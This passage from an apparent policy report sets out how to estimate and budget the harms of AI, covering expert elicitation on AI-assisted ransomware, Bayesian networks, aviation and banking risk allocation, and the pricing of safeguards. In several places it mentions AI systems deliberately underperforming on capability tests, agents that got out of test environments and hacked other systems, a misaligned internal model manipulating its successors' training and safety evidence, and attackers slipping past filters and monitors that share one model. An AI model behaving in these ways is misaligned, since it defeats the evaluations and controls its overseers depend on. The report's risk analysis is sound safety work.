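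Even these two benchmarks are a poor match for some parameters. The study uses Cybench to predict whether victims will pay a ransom, because some of Cybench's puzzles involve encryption, which might affect the negotiation. The study acknowledges that both benchmarks are less than ideal for this. Neither tests how well a model can deceive people, although several of the scenarios begin with a deceptive email.

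In the fifth step, experts estimate how AI changes each parameter. They answer questions of this form: if the hardest task a model can reliably solve is X, and criminals have full access to the model, what is the chance that they complete this step of the attack? For each question, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are, as a percentage, that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers as a group and privately estimate again.

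Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. The nine worked on a single scenario, ransomware against small companies. It had ten parameters and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, with reasons and ranges, and then revise them after a discussion led by experienced forecasters.

The experts disagreed about criminals and their victims as much as about AI, on questions that no test of hacking ability could settle. Some thought AI would bring in few new gangs because the main barriers to entry aren't technical. For example, LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, required new affiliates to deposit one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to skip the big operations and reuse old ransomware code that anyone can download. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating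 a ransom, and whether negotiating skill would matter when many companies have a fixed policy on paying.

Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert estimated a parameter at a third of its baseline value, which would mean that AI makes criminals much less effective, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, but only some did so consistently, and others hardly did at all.

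Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts with different backgrounds, including a malware analyst and a network defender. The model also made estimates for the ransomware scenario so they could compare its answers with the human ones. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect come only from the simulated experts, and one human checked them for implausible values.

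### Combining the estimates

The sixth step combines the separate estimates into a total using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each parameter from within the expert's range, choosing likelier values more often, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times (100,000 in the cyber study) to produce a range of totals, which shows the uncertainty that multiplying only the best guesses would hide.

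In the invented example with AI, one draw might have 110 gangs, 25 attempts each, a 7% success rate and $800,000 of damage per success, for a total of $154 million. Another might have 150 gangs, 40 attempts each, a 12% success rate and $2 million of damage per success, for a total of $1.44 billion. Because the parameters are multiplied together, the total is very large when all of them are somewhat high. Such draws tend to pull the average well above the most likely total.

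Within each draw, the computer takes every parameter from the same expert, because someone who expects AI to attract many new gangs may also expect more attempts and more damage. If it mixed experts' answers in one draw, high and low answers would often cancel out, and the final range would make the group look more certain than it was.

If the upper end of that range, the 95th percentile, is $1 billion, the experts' answers imply a 5% chance that the *expected* harm is above $1 billion a year. The chance that next year's actual harm exceeds $1 billion can be different, because one very destructive attack could push the harm in a bad year far above the average. The method's output can therefore be compared with a cap on expected harm, but not with a tail limit such as "at most a 0.01% chance per year of a loss above $10 billion". Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably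 underestimates the total where rare, very large losses matter most, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

### Bayesian networks

Murray and colleagues combine their parameters in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. In the cyber study, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the steps of the attack and the other parameters, and from these to the total harm. A network requires a probability for each quantity given every combination of values of the quantities with arrows pointing to it. It then produces a probability distribution for any quantity of interest, such as yearly harm.

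A network is more flexible than a plain multiplication because analysts can update it when new evidence arrives, which makes it suitable for checking a model against a threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model can write working attacks on hospital software. If it can, the yearly chance of a serious attack is 4%, and if it can't, 1%. Before any testing, the estimated risk is

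(0.30 × 4%) + (0.70 × 1%) = 1.9% a year.

The developer then runs a test that a capable model passes 90% of the time and an incapable one passes 20% of the time by luck. If the model passes, the chance that it is capable rises to

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 66%

and the estimated risk rises to about 3% a year. If the developer's limit were 2.5%, this one result would put the model over it.

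If the model fails the test, the chance that it is capable falls to about 5%, assuming the test misses one capable model in ten. If testers were bad at drawing out the model's abilities, or if the model deliberately underperformed, the test might miss half of all capable models, and the chance would fall only to 21%. Murray and colleagues' network doesn't include this problem yet, but they expect it to outweigh every other source of error in a large network, because one misleading set of tests would lower the estimates in all the scenarios at once.

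They also kept their network simple in other ways. Each step depends only on the previous step and a benchmark score, and the number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success, although easier crimes would presumably attract more criminals. Analysts can use the network to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but they can't use it to work backwards, for example to infer from success at one step how likely success was at another. A fuller network would allow that, but it would need many more estimates from experts, who are already hard to recruit.

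### What the cyber study found

Estimated harm was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of 2025, and higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve essentially every task in both benchmarks. The AI of 2025 increased estimated harm most in the amateur phishing scenario. The reason given in the simulated experts' explanations was its ability to write personalised emails and gather information about victims. Neither benchmark measures those abilities, so this result depends on the language model's prior assumptions about AI and very little on the test scores.

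The parameter that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario. In some it was the number of attackers, and in others it was the success rate or the damage. It was never the number of attempts per attacker, because the simulated experts thought gangs would still limit their attacks to avoid the police and would run short of infrastructure.

The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts reasoned that an unreliable tool might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of very high values that raised the average, and that the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrower, more even ranges. This lowered the average even when the simulated experts expected AI to make little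 difference, so the reductions are at least partly a product of the method. The same habit may have shrunk some of the increases elsewhere.

For ransomware against small companies, the study gives totals in dollars. The simulated experts' answers put the most likely expected harm at $103 million a year with the AI of 2025, with a range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. For an AI that had mastered both benchmarks, the figure was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. (The first figure is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but the two aren't comparable: the baseline multiplies the most likely values, while the other is the peak of a lopsided distribution.)

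The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, and 17 times the most likely value. If a regulator required a safety buffer large enough to cover the top of the range, a company could release only products whose most likely harm was at most a seventeenth of its allowance. With no buffer, the company might unknowingly exceed its allowance many times over.

The human experts estimated more risk than the simulated ones. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, if the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The actual gap was smaller, but at its widest, the human experts' estimate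 of the increase in total harm was still more than ten times the simulated one.

This comparison can't show which group was right, because nobody has measured the true values. But it does mean that the results for the other eight scenarios might have been much higher if people had supplied the estimates. Unlike the humans as a group, the simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a model that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told it could solve all the easier ones too.

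Some of the study's other simplifications raise its estimates. The study assumes that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI, but a developer would reduce the harm by limiting who can use a model or by blocking harmful requests. It also leaves out new defences, including those that use AI.

The nine results don't add up to a figure for all cybercrime, which is a serious gap for a risk budget. The researchers had to define each scenario very narrowly to make the questions answerable, so the ransomware scenario covers about ten gangs that use one way of breaking in. Murray and colleagues say that they gave up breadth for detail, and that decision-makers would ideally have a number for total risk to compare with their risk tolerance.

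In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for setting priorities, such as choosing which stage of an attack to defend first. They also argue that publishing numbers lets experts see where they disagree.

### When models outgrow the tests

The study's numbers also went out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o, OpenAI's best-known model in May 2024, solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks Anthropic tested it on. Both benchmarks are largely too easy for models released since then.

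This breaks the link between scores and risk. The highest level of ability the experts considered was solving nearly every task. Every model beyond that level gets the same estimate, $196 million a year for the ransomware scenario, whether it can only just finish the hardest task or can run a whole criminal campaign without help. If a company relied on the mapping, its estimated risk would stop rising at the point where its models became most dangerous. The two benchmarks now fail the method's requirement that an indicator be unsaturated.

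If analysts switch to a harder test, they have to ask experts again what each score implies for each parameter, because the earlier answers don't carry over. Murray and colleagues report that one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant field well enough to do it. If models master a benchmark within a year or so, a company would have to keep repeating this work. Simulated experts would make it much faster, but at present they would also produce the low estimates described above.

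Analysts could also combine many tests into one measure of underlying ability and link the risk to that measure. They could then add harder tests at the top of the scale without starting again. Murray and colleagues list this as future work. A combined measure would also help with the fact that models don't solve tasks in a neat order of difficulty, which was a problem even before the benchmarks were saturated.

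Murray and colleagues' use of BountyBench shows how awkward this can be. Their best result came from OpenAI's coding agent, which found five of the flaws. In their ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and including the 15th would take the sum past 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three that were much harder. A criminal needs only one working attack, so the hardest task a model can solve may matter more than the model's position on such a scale.

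### Estimating in bands

Some researchers doubt that the risk of advanced AI can be estimated precisely. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) builds on the methods engineers use to estimate the chance of a meltdown at a nuclear plant. Engineers divide the plant into components such as pumps and valves, look up how often each one fails, and calculate the chance that several fail together. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and a capable AI system can find ways to cause harm that its designers never listed. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask for an order of magnitude instead of a point estimate for rare and unprecedented events.

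Their assessors go systematically through what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and look for ways in which each of these could lead to harm. For each route they place the likelihood in one band and the severity in another, and write down their evidence and assumptions. Murray and colleagues describe the result as a matrix with ten levels of risk, in which severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. They give the formula for likelihood as

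P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

If a model has a 50% chance of having some dangerous skill, a 2% chance that someone misuses it, and a 10% chance that the misuse causes harm, the estimated risk of harm is their product, 0.1%. This formula takes three judgements, where the six-step method might need a dozen for a single attack, but it gives less information about where an attack could be stopped.

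Assessors can use almost any kind of input, including benchmark scores, red-teaming results, the system's specifications, expert opinion and experience with similar systems. A workbook combines the results into a report card that gives a risk level for every hazard assessed and the reasons for it. The method isn't built around a benchmark, so it is less affected when one becomes saturated. It also has a wider scope. Wisakanto and colleagues include indirect harms that spread through society, whereas Murray and colleagues do not claim that their own method works for slow and diffuse effects such as job losses. However, the broader method relies more on the assessors' judgement, and two teams could give the same hazard different risk levels.

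Bands are awkward to use in a budget. A hazard with a yearly likelihood of 0.1% to 1% that would cause $100 million to $1 billion of damage has an expected harm of $100,000 to $10 million a year. Ten such hazards would total $1 million to $100 million a year, so the developer could not tell whether it was within a budget of $20 million. But the ransomware estimate, which looks more precise, also spans more than a factor of 100 once its uncertainty is included.

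Bands can still decide the clearest cases. If the likelihood were the same but the damage were between $100 billion and $1 trillion, the expected harm would be at least $100 million a year. The developer would know without a better estimate that the expected harm from this hazard alone was at least five times the whole budget.

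## Dividing the budget among hazards, stages, developers and years

A risk estimate for one hazard is of limited use until the developer knows how much of the budget that hazard may use. Aircraft engineers have divided risk budgets this way since the 1960s. Their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours was originally set at one-hundredth of a larger total.

### How aviation divided its total

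When British regulators certified Concorde, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours, according to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers. They guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of these accidents, so they wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight-hours.

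Checking a design against that total was impractical, because it meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results. An engineer working on the hydraulics couldn't know how much of the total the autopilot had already used. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 system failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

(1 in 10 million per hour) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per hour.

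*AMJ 25.1309*, the European counterpart of the American guidance, describes the figure of 100 failures as an arbitrary assumption. If an aircraft had 300 such failures, each exactly at its limit, the total risk would be three times what the regulators wanted. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, and it warns that the numbers are not accident-rate goals.

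Besides setting numerical limits, the American rules require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. So a manufacturer can't leave out a backup by arguing that the main part almost never breaks.

AI developers would find it harder to divide a budget this way. Nobody knows how many ways an advanced model could cause a catastrophe, and each new ability may add more. A developer could leave part of its budget unassigned to cover unlisted hazards, but it has no safety record comparable to aviation's decades of safe flights to show that it set aside enough. The American guidance also excludes sabotage from the outside events that engineers must consider, whereas deliberate misuse is one of the main hazards of AI.

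### Adding and multiplying

When either of two causes is enough to produce a harm, the probability of the harm is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

For rare causes the last term is tiny, so analysts can just add the probabilities. Expected harms add exactly, even when the causes are linked, as long as analysts count each loss only once.

When a harm requires several barriers to fail, and they fail independently, the probability of the harm is the product of their failure probabilities. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 100 requests for help with ransomware, and a separate monitor that reads the model's answers also misses 1 in 100. If the two fail independently, 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. But the developer may have built both from the same language model, so that they tend to miss the same requests. If one in ten of the requests that get past the filter also gets past the monitor,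 1 in 1,000 gets through, ten times as many. Attackers also look for disguises that work on both, and reuse the ones they find.

The FAA tells engineers to search for shared causes of failure, such as a fire, a power loss, a sensor that feeds several systems or a mistake by a maintenance crew. It counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By that standard, two AI safeguards built on the same model would count as one until the developer showed that they fail independently.

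The agency also limits how far one reliable part can make up for an unreliable one. In one of its examples, a catastrophe requires two failures. One has a 2.5 in 10 million chance of happening during a flight. The other can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours and has a 4 in 1,000 chance of happening in that time. The combined chance is one in a billion, but the design still does not comply, because the chance of the hidden failure may not exceed 1 in 1,000. A similar minimum standard for each AI safeguard would stop a developer from relying on an excellent filter to make up for broken monitoring.

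### Charging each part for its effect on the total

Simple addition works for expected harm but not for tail risk, because the worst years for different hazards may not coincide. Banks have the same difficulty. They hold capital against an unusually bad year and want to charge each business unit for its part of it. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, sets out a method called Euler allocation, which charges each unit according to how fast the bank's total risk would rise if that unit grew slightly:

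share of unit i = ∂f/∂uᵢ, evaluated where every u equals 1

Here f(u₁, …, uₙ) is the risk of the whole bank when each unit i is uᵢ times its present size. If making a unit 1% larger would raise the bank's total risk by $180,000, the unit's share is $18 million.

Suppose a bank measures risk by how much its yearly losses vary, using the standard deviation. It has two independent units with standard deviations of $30 million and $40 million. The standard deviation for the whole bank is √(30² + 40²) = $50 million, which is less than the sum of $70 million because the two units rarely have a bad year together. The Euler shares are 30²/50 = $18 million and 40²/50 = $32 million, which add up to the bank's $50 million.

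A bank might instead charge each unit the difference between the bank's total risk with and without that unit. Removing the smaller unit would lower the total from $50 million to $40 million, and removing the larger one would lower it to $30 million. The charges would then be $10 million and $20 million, leaving $20 million of the total unallocated. Tasche shows that, for smooth risk measures under which the combined risk of units never exceeds the sum of their separate risks, these charges can add up to less than the total but never more.

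Euler shares add up to the total only if the total changes smoothly as the units grow and exactly doubles when every unit doubles. The ransomware calculation in the previous section fails the second condition. Raising the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the success rate by 1% each would raise the harm by about 3%, so their shares would add up to three times the harm. The rule can divide a total among hazards, but not among the factors multiplied together within one hazard.

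A developer could limit tail risk by capping the average loss in the worst 1% of years. Each hazard's share of that average is the average loss it causes in those same years. Suppose analysts simulate 100,000 years and find that losses average $2 billion in the worst 1,000. If cyber misuse causes $1.7 billion of that, it accounts for 85% of the tail risk, even if it causes a much smaller share of the harm in an ordinary year.

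Banks also use a simpler measure, value-at-risk, which is the loss they expect to exceed in only, say, 1% of years. *Some properties of Euler capital allocation* (2024) points out that, under this measure, two portfolios can need more capital together than the total they need separately. Similarly, suppose two teams at an AI developer each manage an independent hazard with a 0.9% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss. Each team meets a 1% limit on that chance, but the developer exceeds it because the chance of at least one such loss is 1.8%.

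Euler allocation has critics in finance too. Tasche cites work arguing that it doesn't suit large institutions that manage risk in separate departments, and other work concluding that insurers don't need to allocate capital at all. Estimates of the shares can also vary widely, since they depend on a few extreme years. With AI, a developer releases a whole model or none, so it may not make sense to ask what would happen if a release were 1% larger.

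### Shares for hazards

Campos and colleagues would divide the budget among a model's capabilities. They observe that developers have few mitigations for the most serious risks. In practice, developers can therefore adjust only how capable their models become, so a small share for cyber misuse acts as a limit on hacking ability. But one ability can contribute to several hazards. Better coding helps ransomware gangs and also lets an AI agent do more damage by mistake. Dividing the budget by hazard instead makes it easier to avoid counting the same harm twice.

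CENTRY, the monitoring proposal by Banerjee and Raju, divides the budget among a system's datasets, hardware and models. These parts can interact, so it may not be possible to tell from a system's behaviour which one is responsible for a risk. If a model is dangerous only when it has trained on certain data and runs on powerful hardware, the split among the three depends on how the analysts calibrate their ratings. The total budget must therefore also cover any risk that the three estimates leave out. The overall test covers only the sum, but the software is designed to keep all three parts within their own limits over a set period, with at least a stated probability.

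Suppose a regulator lets a developer add up to $100 million of expected harm a year. The developer divides this budget by hazard, assigning $60 million to cyber misuse and $40 million to accidents caused by its agents, such as deleting a customer's records. Assume that ransomware gangs can get a capable model only from this developer, so all $240 million of the extra ransomware harm estimated earlier counts against it.

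| Hazard | Estimated harm per year | Share | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | $240 million | $60 million | $180 million (75%) |
| Agent accidents | $60 million | $40 million | $20 million (33%) |
| Total | $300 million | $100 million | $200 million (67%) |

If the budget were instead split in proportion to the estimated risks, cyber misuse would get $80 million and agent accidents $20 million, and both teams would have to cut their risk by two-thirds. A team could then get a larger share by exaggerating its starting risk, even though the equal cuts look fair. An equal split, like aviation's, removes that incentive but doesn't account for how useful each activity is or how hard its risk is to reduce.

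The developer also has to decide whether one team may use another team's unused share. If it could cheaply cut the risk from agent accidents to $10 million, a pooled cap of $100 million would let the risk from cyber misuse stay at $90 million. This might cost less than meeting both shares, but a hospital that loses its records to ransomware gains nothing from fewer accidents elsewhere. The transfer is also only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. If the true figure for agent accidents were $30 million, the total would be $120 million, although the developer had recorded $100 million. It is therefore safer to allow transfers only when the share would remain unused under a pessimistic estimate.

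### Shares for stages

An aircraft's safety risks begin when it starts flying, but Campos and colleagues note that an AI system can be dangerous before it is released, since a loss of control could happen during training. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report on planned EU investigations of the two companies. A budget that covered only released products would have left these cases out.

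A developer could therefore give a share to each stage of a model's life. Its options for stopping harm narrow as more people gain access:

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can do if harm appears |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Researchers and automated tests | Stop the run and isolate the model |
| Internal use | Employees and the company's own agents | Withdraw access and review the work |
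| Limited release | Selected customers | Cut off particular customers |
| Public release | Anyone with an account | Add filters, ban users or withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy of the model | Warn people, but not recall the copies |

In the invented example, the developer might divide the $40 million for agent accidents into $4 million for training and testing, $10 million for internal use, $6 million for limited release and $20 million for public release. It would move a model to the next stage only if the estimated harm at that stage fit within the stage's share. Developers usually sell one model while training another, so the yearly total has to cover every stage at once.

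Campos and colleagues suggest using scaling laws to forecast a model's abilities before the final training run. These laws are observed patterns in how performance improves with more computing power and data. A developer could use such a forecast to reserve part of its risk budget, or prepare safeguards, before paying for that run. It would still have to test the model during training, because the forecast could be wrong.

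Internal use may need a larger share of the budget than a split by number of users would give it. Anthropic's policy raises the possibility that a misaligned model in wide use inside an AI company could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. The damage might then appear only years later, in a different model. The policy also notes that employees may have tools with fewer restrictions than the public product.

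Companies report less fully on internal use than on public models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research nonprofit in London, Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The reports cover every public model, but they cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. A regulator enforcing a separate share of the risk budget for internal use would also need figures for the other internal models, because many small risks can add up to the whole share.

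Open weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own computers, don't fit a yearly budget. After release, the developer can't take the files back or stop users from removing the model's safeguards, so it has no way to reduce the harm later. If a release would add $15 million of cyber harm a year for four years, the developer should count the full $60 million against its budget at release, not just the first year's $15 million.

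### Shares for developers and years

A limit that looks strict for one company in one year can be loose for an industry over a decade. If n developers each have a yearly probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in t years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If each developer's annual risk, p, is 1%, five developers together have a 4.9% chance of causing a catastrophe in one year. Over ten years, a single developer has a 9.6% chance and five developers have a 39.5% chance, even though none of them exceeds its 1% annual limit.

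To keep the industry's total risk at 1% a year, a regulator would have to limit each of the five developers to about 0.2%. Keeping the total at 1% over a decade would lower each developer's yearly limit to about 0.02%, one-fiftieth of the original allowance. The regulator would also need a yearly cap, because a ten-year cap alone would let a developer take most of its risk in one year.

The risks of different developers are unlikely to be independent. One jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and several companies may make the same mistake in training. If five developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be lower than if their risks were independent, and as low as 1% if all five always failed together. But five failures at once could do far more damage than one, so the lower probability might not be reassuring.

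One developer's products can also make another's more dangerous. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the same London nonprofit, that a criminal may be able to do more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. They also worry that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies. A company that estimated its model's risk in isolation would leave out these combinations.

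There is also no obvious way to divide an industry's total among developers. Equal shares would give a company with a few thousand customers as much as one with a billion, and would give a large company a reason to split itself up. Shares based on current risk would reward the most dangerous developers. Each new developer would also require either shrinking the existing shares or raising the total. Fees and compulsory insurance are other ways to hold companies responsible for their part of a shared risk.

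Risk also accumulates over time, because old models stay in use and criminals may find new uses for them. A developer that counted each model against the budget only in the year of its release would appear to start each year with no risk from its earlier models.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Some companies' safety frameworks allow them to relax their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

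OpenAI's clause, among the most detailed, let the company lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer had released a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI also had to judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Meta included the comparison in its definition of critical risk, which a model met only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model.

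The argument for such clauses is sensible. If a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere, a strict filter costs the developer money and annoys honest users without preventing the crime. Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument in its current policy, saying that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. For this reason Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever others did. But the current policy also commits the company to aim to follow stricter industry-wide standards when it is confident that its competitors are doing so.

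Williams and colleagues object that the total risk stays the same only under conditions that often don't hold. Criminals would have to know about the weaker model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Accidents increase with the number of people exposed, so if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms its own users as well. For loss of control, two models that each carry a 1% risk could together carry a roughly 2% chance of an escape.

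A company would also have to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well the competitor's safeguards work. Competitors keep some of their safeguards secret, and companies struggle to measure how well even their own work. When unsure, a company under commercial pressure is likely to assume whatever favours it.

Even accurate comparisons can let the total drift upwards. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which many companies each make a small increase that seems justified on its own. Suppose the industry's yearly risk of catastrophe is 1%, and every company considers a 5% relative increase in that total negligible. If five companies each make four such increases, one after another, the risk reaches about 2.65%. Every company has followed the rule, because each measured its increase from the level the previous company left.

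The choice of baseline can also leave a large risk out of every developer's accounts. Suppose five developers sell equally capable models, and ransomware gangs need only one model to cause the extra $240 million of harm. Withdrawing any one model would change nothing, so each developer could truthfully report that it adds no risk relative to its competitors, and the five reports would add up to zero. This is the most extreme form of the with-and-without problem from banking. Euler allocation can't solve it either, because the total doesn't change smoothly when the models are interchangeable. A regulator would have to divide the $240 million by some agreed rule, for example in proportion to each developer's number of users.

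Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would have caused the same cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that mine. Some jurisdictions still hold every owner liable.

Regulators have not settled whether AI companies may use such comparisons. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice seems to let a company compare its model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft. The Code is less clear about other safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry over time.

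A risk budget could still use a competitor's model as evidence about what criminals can already do. But the cap needs a baseline that stays the same when a competitor lowers its standards, such as the harm expected if the only AI models available were those from 2023.

### Who keeps track of the total

No public body appears to add up the risk from all frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute gives each company a grade from A+ to F, and those grades can't be added to give a probability of catastrophe. GovAI sees Anthropic's risk reports as a way for the company to signal concern about the industry as a whole. But Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' unreleased models, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome of any assessment of industry-wide risk.

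Under the FAA's process, aircraft makers have to assess the whole aircraft after assessing each system, to catch problems that cross from one system to another. To assess the combined risk from AI developers in a similar way, a regulator would need estimates from every developer in the same unit, for the same period and against the same baseline. It would also need access to models that developers use internally, and the power to reduce developers' shares of the risk budget if the total was too high.

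## Choosing safety measures within the budget

A developer whose estimated risk is above its limit has to decide which safety measures to adopt. Measures cost money and often make the product less useful, so the developer will look for the set that brings the risk down to the limit with the least expense and loss of usefulness.

### Minimising cost under a cap

Suppose each measure i costs cᵢ a year and multiplies the expected harm from hazard h by a factor mᵢₕ. A factor of 0.4 leaves 40% of the harm, and a factor of 1 means that the measure does nothing for that hazard. If Rₕ is the harm from hazard h before any measures and B is the cap, the developer's problem is to choose the set of measures that will

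minimise Σ cᵢ, subject to Σₕ (Rₕ × Π mᵢₕ) ≤ B

where Σ cᵢ adds up the costs of the chosen measures and Π mᵢₕ multiplies their factors together.

Every measure therefore needs a price and an estimated effect. Caputo and colleagues illustrate this with arbitrary numbers. In their example, training a model to refuse harmful requests costs $500,000 and cuts "elicitation", meaning people's success at getting dangerous help from the model, by 10%.

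If stopping a tenth of attempts reduced harm by a tenth, this technique would prevent $24 million of harm a year from a $240 million hazard but only $400,000 from a $4 million hazard, which is less than the technique costs. Harm might fall by less than a tenth, though, because the technique could stop only the clumsiest attempts and leave nearly all the serious criminals unaffected.

Caputo and colleagues expect a priced menu like this to encourage innovation, because a developer that found a cheaper or more effective measure could release its products more easily.

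### Four measures and a $100 million cap

In the previous section's example, a developer had $240 million of expected harm a year from cyber misuse, $60 million from agent accidents and a cap of $100 million. Suppose it can choose from four measures:

| Measure | Cost per year | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that detect and block misuse | $12 million | Multiplies cyber harm by 0.4 |
| Identity checks on customers | $20 million | Multiplies cyber harm by 0.5 |
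| Faster response to abuse | $4 million | Multiplies cyber harm by 0.8 |
| Limits on what agents may do without permission | $6 million | Multiplies accident harm by 0.5 |

These four measures can form 16 different sets, counting the empty one. Only three of the sets meet the cap:

| Set | Cost | Cyber harm left | Accident harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, identity checks, abuse response | $36 million | $38.4 million | $60 million | $98.4 million |
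| Classifiers, identity checks, permission limits | $38 million | $48 million | $30 million | $78 million |
| All four | $42 million | $38.4 million | $30 million | $68.4 million |

If the developer has to meet only the total budget, it will choose the three cyber measures for $36 million. If it also has to keep cyber misuse under $60 million and accidents under $40 million, the cheapest option is the $38 million set.

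A developer that always bought the measure with the highest return per dollar would overspend. The classifiers and the abuse response each remove $12 of harm per dollar when used alone. But once the classifiers are running, only $96 million of cyber harm is left for the abuse response to reduce, and its return drops to $4.80 per dollar. The permission limits return $5, so the developer would buy them second and the abuse response third. The remaining harm would be $106.8 million, still above the risk budget, so the developer would have to add the identity checks and pay for all four measures. If the list of measures is short, the developer can avoid this by comparing every possible set. Twenty measures would give about a million sets, which a computer can still search quickly.

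A weakness of any hard limit is that a developer slightly over it can save money by lowering its risk estimate instead of adding safety measures. The set without identity checks costs $22 million and exceeds the risk cap by $6.8 million, while the cheapest set that complies costs $14 million more. The developer could avoid that extra cost by finding a reason to lower its risk estimate by about 6%. Such a reason would be easy to find, since the ransomware estimates described earlier ranged over a factor of 200.

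### Going below the cap

Moving from the $36 million set to the $38 million set would remove another $20.4 million of expected harm for $2 million more. The cap gives the developer no reason to spend that money, but the British "reasonably practicable" rule described earlier would give it one.

The Court of Appeal gave that rule its classic form in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The court held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if it can show a "gross disproportion" between the two, meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

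This differs from an ordinary cost-benefit test, under which a company could refuse any measure that cost more than the harm it prevented. Under the British rule, the company may have to adopt such a measure, and it has the burden of proof. The law sets no exact ratio, but at the inquiry into the Sizewell reactor, the Health and Safety Executive suggested that costs could reasonably be about twice the benefit where the risk to the public was low, and up to ten times where it was high.

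The developer in the example would have to spend the extra $2 million. It would also have to add the abuse response to the $38 million set, since that would remove $9.6 million of harm for $4 million. It would have to include the refusal technique from the Oxford memo too, because the technique would remove 10% of the remaining $38.4 million of cyber harm, or $3.84 million, for $500,000. But if another $30 million measure removed only $3 million of harm, the developer would have a good case for leaving it out, because its cost would be ten times its benefit.

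The rule would be harder to apply to AI than to a mine. To compare costs and benefits, a regulator has to put a money value on deaths, and the estimated benefit of an AI safeguard may be wrong by more than the permitted ratio. British regulators usually avoid much of this calculation by asking whether a company follows recognised good practice. AI has less settled practice because a safeguard can be outdated within a year. Still, the rule would require a developer to explain why it had rejected a cheap measure.

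### When measures overlap

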